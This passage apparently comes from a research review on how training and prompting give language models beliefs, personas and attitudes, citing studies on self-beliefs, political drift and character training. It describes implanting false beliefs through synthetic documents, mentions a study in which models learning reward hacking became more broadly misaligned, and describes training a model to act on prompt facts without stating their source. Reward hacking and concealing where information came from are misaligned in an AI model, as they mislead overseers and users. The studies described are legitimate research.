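A developer can also describe a belief in the prompt, much as the movie chatbot received opinions in its profile. Wu and colleagues tried a one-sentence statement, a longer persona description, and that description followed by up to 32 training examples. The most effective prompt for each model shifted the model's choices by 7 to 21 points, nearly as much as training did.

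The difference emerged when they controlled for textual similarity. They measured how closely each reply resembled the training replies and the reply that expressed the trained belief, and added both measures to the equation. If a model were only choosing similar text, the coefficient for the belief should fall to about zero.

| How the model received the belief | Belief coefficient | After controlling for similarity |
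|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Persona description in the prompt | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Similarity and tone explained nearly all of the persona description's effect, but after training, the belief still had an effect beyond those two factors. This finding is the closest to the 2020 argument because it suggests that models can follow a description largely by matching its content, while training on consistent replies teaches them something more.

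The control is rough, though, because the reply that expresses the trained belief is always perfectly similar to itself, so the similarity measure partly duplicates B. This probably explains why the 95% interval for training widened so much, from 0.33–0.39 to 0.25–0.78. The researchers also added this analysis after seeing the main results. Still, they applied the same control to training and to the persona description, and the two intervals do not overlap.

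Prompts can change more than wording. In 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, a belief supplied in the prompt also changed behaviour on tasks outside the questionnaire. These models had no special training in following profiles, whereas the movie chatbot had been fine-tuned to use them.

### Whose belief is it?

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in four ways. The table shows the resulting shift in percentage points.

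| How the training sentences appeared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned most from sentences they had to produce as their own replies. First-person wording alone was not enough, since the thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts. But even the worksheet examples had at least half the effect of the models' own replies.

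The models only weakly linked the belief to whoever held it. Training on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements of Sam more than their judgements of themselves, and training on their own replies did the reverse, but the difference was only 2 to 4 points. Judgements of Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed almost as much as judgements of Sam or the model itself. A model trained to call itself incapable had thus mostly learned to judge people in general as incapable. Berg and Kaiser's models similarly did not clearly distinguish whose experience had been pleasant.

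Mixing beliefs in the training data weakened the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced 20 to 80% of the training replies with either neutral replies or replies expressing the other two negative beliefs. The model's preference for the intended belief was 6.2 points weaker when the replacements expressed other beliefs than when they were neutral. The same should happen with an ordinary corpus, because its writers disagree.

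The shift in belief partly persisted when the model's role changed. During training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues removed this description or told the model it was a helpful assistant, the shift kept between 44 and 88% of its size. That is more than one would expect if the model had only learned to play a part with a counsellor, but the role may still have mattered.

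In a further check, the researchers measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to produce each reply after the words "Say something", and subtracted this from its score on the questionnaire. The shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had mostly made certain replies more likely whatever the question. A pervasive belief about itself could cause this, but so could a general preference for certain kinds of sentence.

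### Saying "I don't know"

Behaviour on unrelated tasks helps to decide between these interpretations, because those tasks call for different replies. Wu and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added the option "I don't know". On questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model had answered correctly without this option, the "incapable" versions gave it an average probability of 10 to 20%, and the "capable" versions 3 to 4%. The ratio between the two ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 across five sets of adapters.

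Copied phrases are unlikely to explain this. "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies, and in 5 of the "worthless" replies, which had a smaller effect on the task. The ratio compares two trained versions, so part of the gap may come from "capable" models becoming overconfident.

Models trained on "worthless" also became less likely to state a need of their own than those trained on "worthy". These two predictions, made before testing, held in all five sets of adapters. Much of the other behaviour depended on tone instead. All the negative beliefs lowered the models' confidence and made them give up more often on hard problems, and "unlovable" had no clear behavioural effect of its own. Even Gemma's "I don't know" results look more like an effect of tone. The gap between its "incapable" and "capable" versions was 11.9 points, but the other two pairs of beliefs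 also produced gaps of 6.2 and 7.4.

A model's beliefs about itself may also generalise more easily than its attitudes towards outside objects, since a belief that it is incapable is relevant to almost any task, while a dislike of *Pulp Fiction* is relevant to few. A model could acquire a broad outlook from a few hundred replies and still confuse its opinions of two films.

### Opinions about economics, music and sport

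In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat came closer to testing attitudes towards outside objects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, then asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. A model rated the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Right-leaning training lowered the average rating by 0.186, and left-leaning training raised it by 0.168. Training on musical tastes also changed political answers, with a preference for country music shifting them to the right.

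These results suggest that models infer a kind of speaker from a few opinions and then express the other opinions such a speaker would hold. The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. In Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09. On an established opinion survey, GPT-4.1's partisan score fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

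Graham and colleagues also compared training with prompting. Examples in the prompt shifted answers about economics almost as much as training did, but had much less effect on other subjects. Training had an advantage in this comparison because it used 200 examples, while the prompt contained 5. Persona descriptions strongly changed the tone but changed the underlying ideology less coherently, which resembles Wu and colleagues' result.

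Changing the tone of the training text can also change the substance of a model's answers. For one dataset, the researchers rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing their content. The model trained on them challenged dangerous delusions less firmly (its average pushback score fell from 0.74 to 0.58). Its answers about health also moved 0.48 towards credulity on a scale of 0 to 1. However, its answers to harmless control questions moved 0.27 in the same direction, so the rating model may have partly scored the wellness style as credulity. The rewritten answers also contrasted "pure" with "compromised" food, which arguably expresses an attitude as well as a tone.

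A change in a model's answers may not reflect a coherent attitude. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained Qwen2.5 32B to favour sports teams from either the American South or the coastal states, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both versions' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear direction.

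When asked to explain an unusual answer, the models often contradicted themselves. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the southern model sometimes defended the score, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the training may only have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. Naming a favourite team probably reveals too little about a speaker's politics to teach a model a consistent outlook.

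### Training a whole character

Developers of assistants use character training to give a model a consistent personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a version of the method and used it to train three small open models on 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic. It has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
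2. A larger model answers questions in character, and the smaller model learns to prefer these answers to its own earlier ones.
3. The smaller model writes about its own character and converses with itself, then trains on about 12,000 of these texts.

To measure the effect of training, Maiya and colleagues let the models choose which of two traits to express, and ranked about 150 traits by how often the models chose them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character. The training had given different models much the same preferences about how to behave.

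The third step made the character more persistent. The researchers began each conversation with a reply from the untrained model and then asked the trained one to "tell me more". They used a classifier to identify the character from the second reply. Its F-scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models after the full training, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 without the third step. In another test, models trained to have a character also kept it better when told to stop role-playing than models given the character in a prompt.

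A classifier can recognise a sarcastic or poetic reply by its style. Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes "manner over content". In their main example, models with five different characters all decline to help someone buy steroids, each in its own voice. Such results show that a model has a stable tone, but not that it has a stable attitude, such as a lasting dislike of a film.

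Other researchers have trained more specific preferences. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a model to prefer certain cheeses and American companies, and it then chose them almost every time. Later training that rewarded breaking other rules in the model's constitution often eroded its preference for America. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that a trained aversion to risk carried over to larger stakes and to resources other than money. How well this worked depended strongly on the model family. The training also unintentionally made all four models favour short-term rewards more.

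### Holding a belief under challenge

Wu and colleagues did not test whether their models' beliefs withstood contrary evidence or long conversations. The best evidence on this concerns factual beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. The first two conditions closely match what psychologists expect of a strong attitude.

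Researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They either put the fact in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20, or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. Both methods made the model use the fact in related tasks. But when another model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually kept it. Training was less reliable for blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

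The model learned from unlabeled documents with the ordinary prediction loss. Text prediction can therefore produce a belief that resists argument, provided the text is consistent. Slocum and colleagues did not test normative beliefs, which are closer to attitudes. An opinion might be easier to implant than a factual belief because no fact contradicts it, or easier to abandon because the model can treat it as a matter of taste.

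*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to a belief about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It adds direct questions about the model's opinions and asks the model to judge its own hacking. In its experiments, training on documents did not prevent the model from becoming more broadly misaligned once it learned to hack. Implanting a belief about a behaviour may therefore not control what the behaviour leads to.

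In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared ways of training models to play historical figures, including Darwin, and similar characters. Each model first made a false claim that its character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. The user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table shows how often the models stood by the claim and how often they reasoned from it in a separate task.

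| Model | Training | Stood by the claim (%) | Reasoned from it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuning on 300 replies in character | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open Character Training | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuning on 300 replies in character | 17.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Open Character Training | 41.6 | 53.8 |

After the simpler fine-tuning, the models sounded convincing but usually backed down. They often stayed in character as they did, which shows that a model can keep a stable voice without having stable beliefs. Character training made the beliefs much firmer. Llama defended only 13.5% of false claims that its character would have rejected, so the training did not just make it stubborn.

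The evidence from models' activations is weaker. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, to score statements on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. In Llama, the simpler fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by 0.05, and character training raised them by 0.12. The model defended these claims much more often after training, but its internal representation of them moved only slightly towards that of true statements. The probe may also partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

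Character training involves far more text than 300 replies, so the amount of training could explain part of its advantage. Both versions also had a description of the character in the prompt during the test, so the results don't show whether the beliefs would hold without that description.

Training can also make a model treat information in its prompt more like something it knows. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt for each document. They then gave it new facts and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. The rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because it almost always said where a fact came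 from when it went along with it.

The movie chatbot had to do much the same with each new profile. The result suggests that practice with many different profiles matters, though the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. When challenged repeatedly, the model still gave up facts from its prompt more readily than models trained directly on a single fact did.
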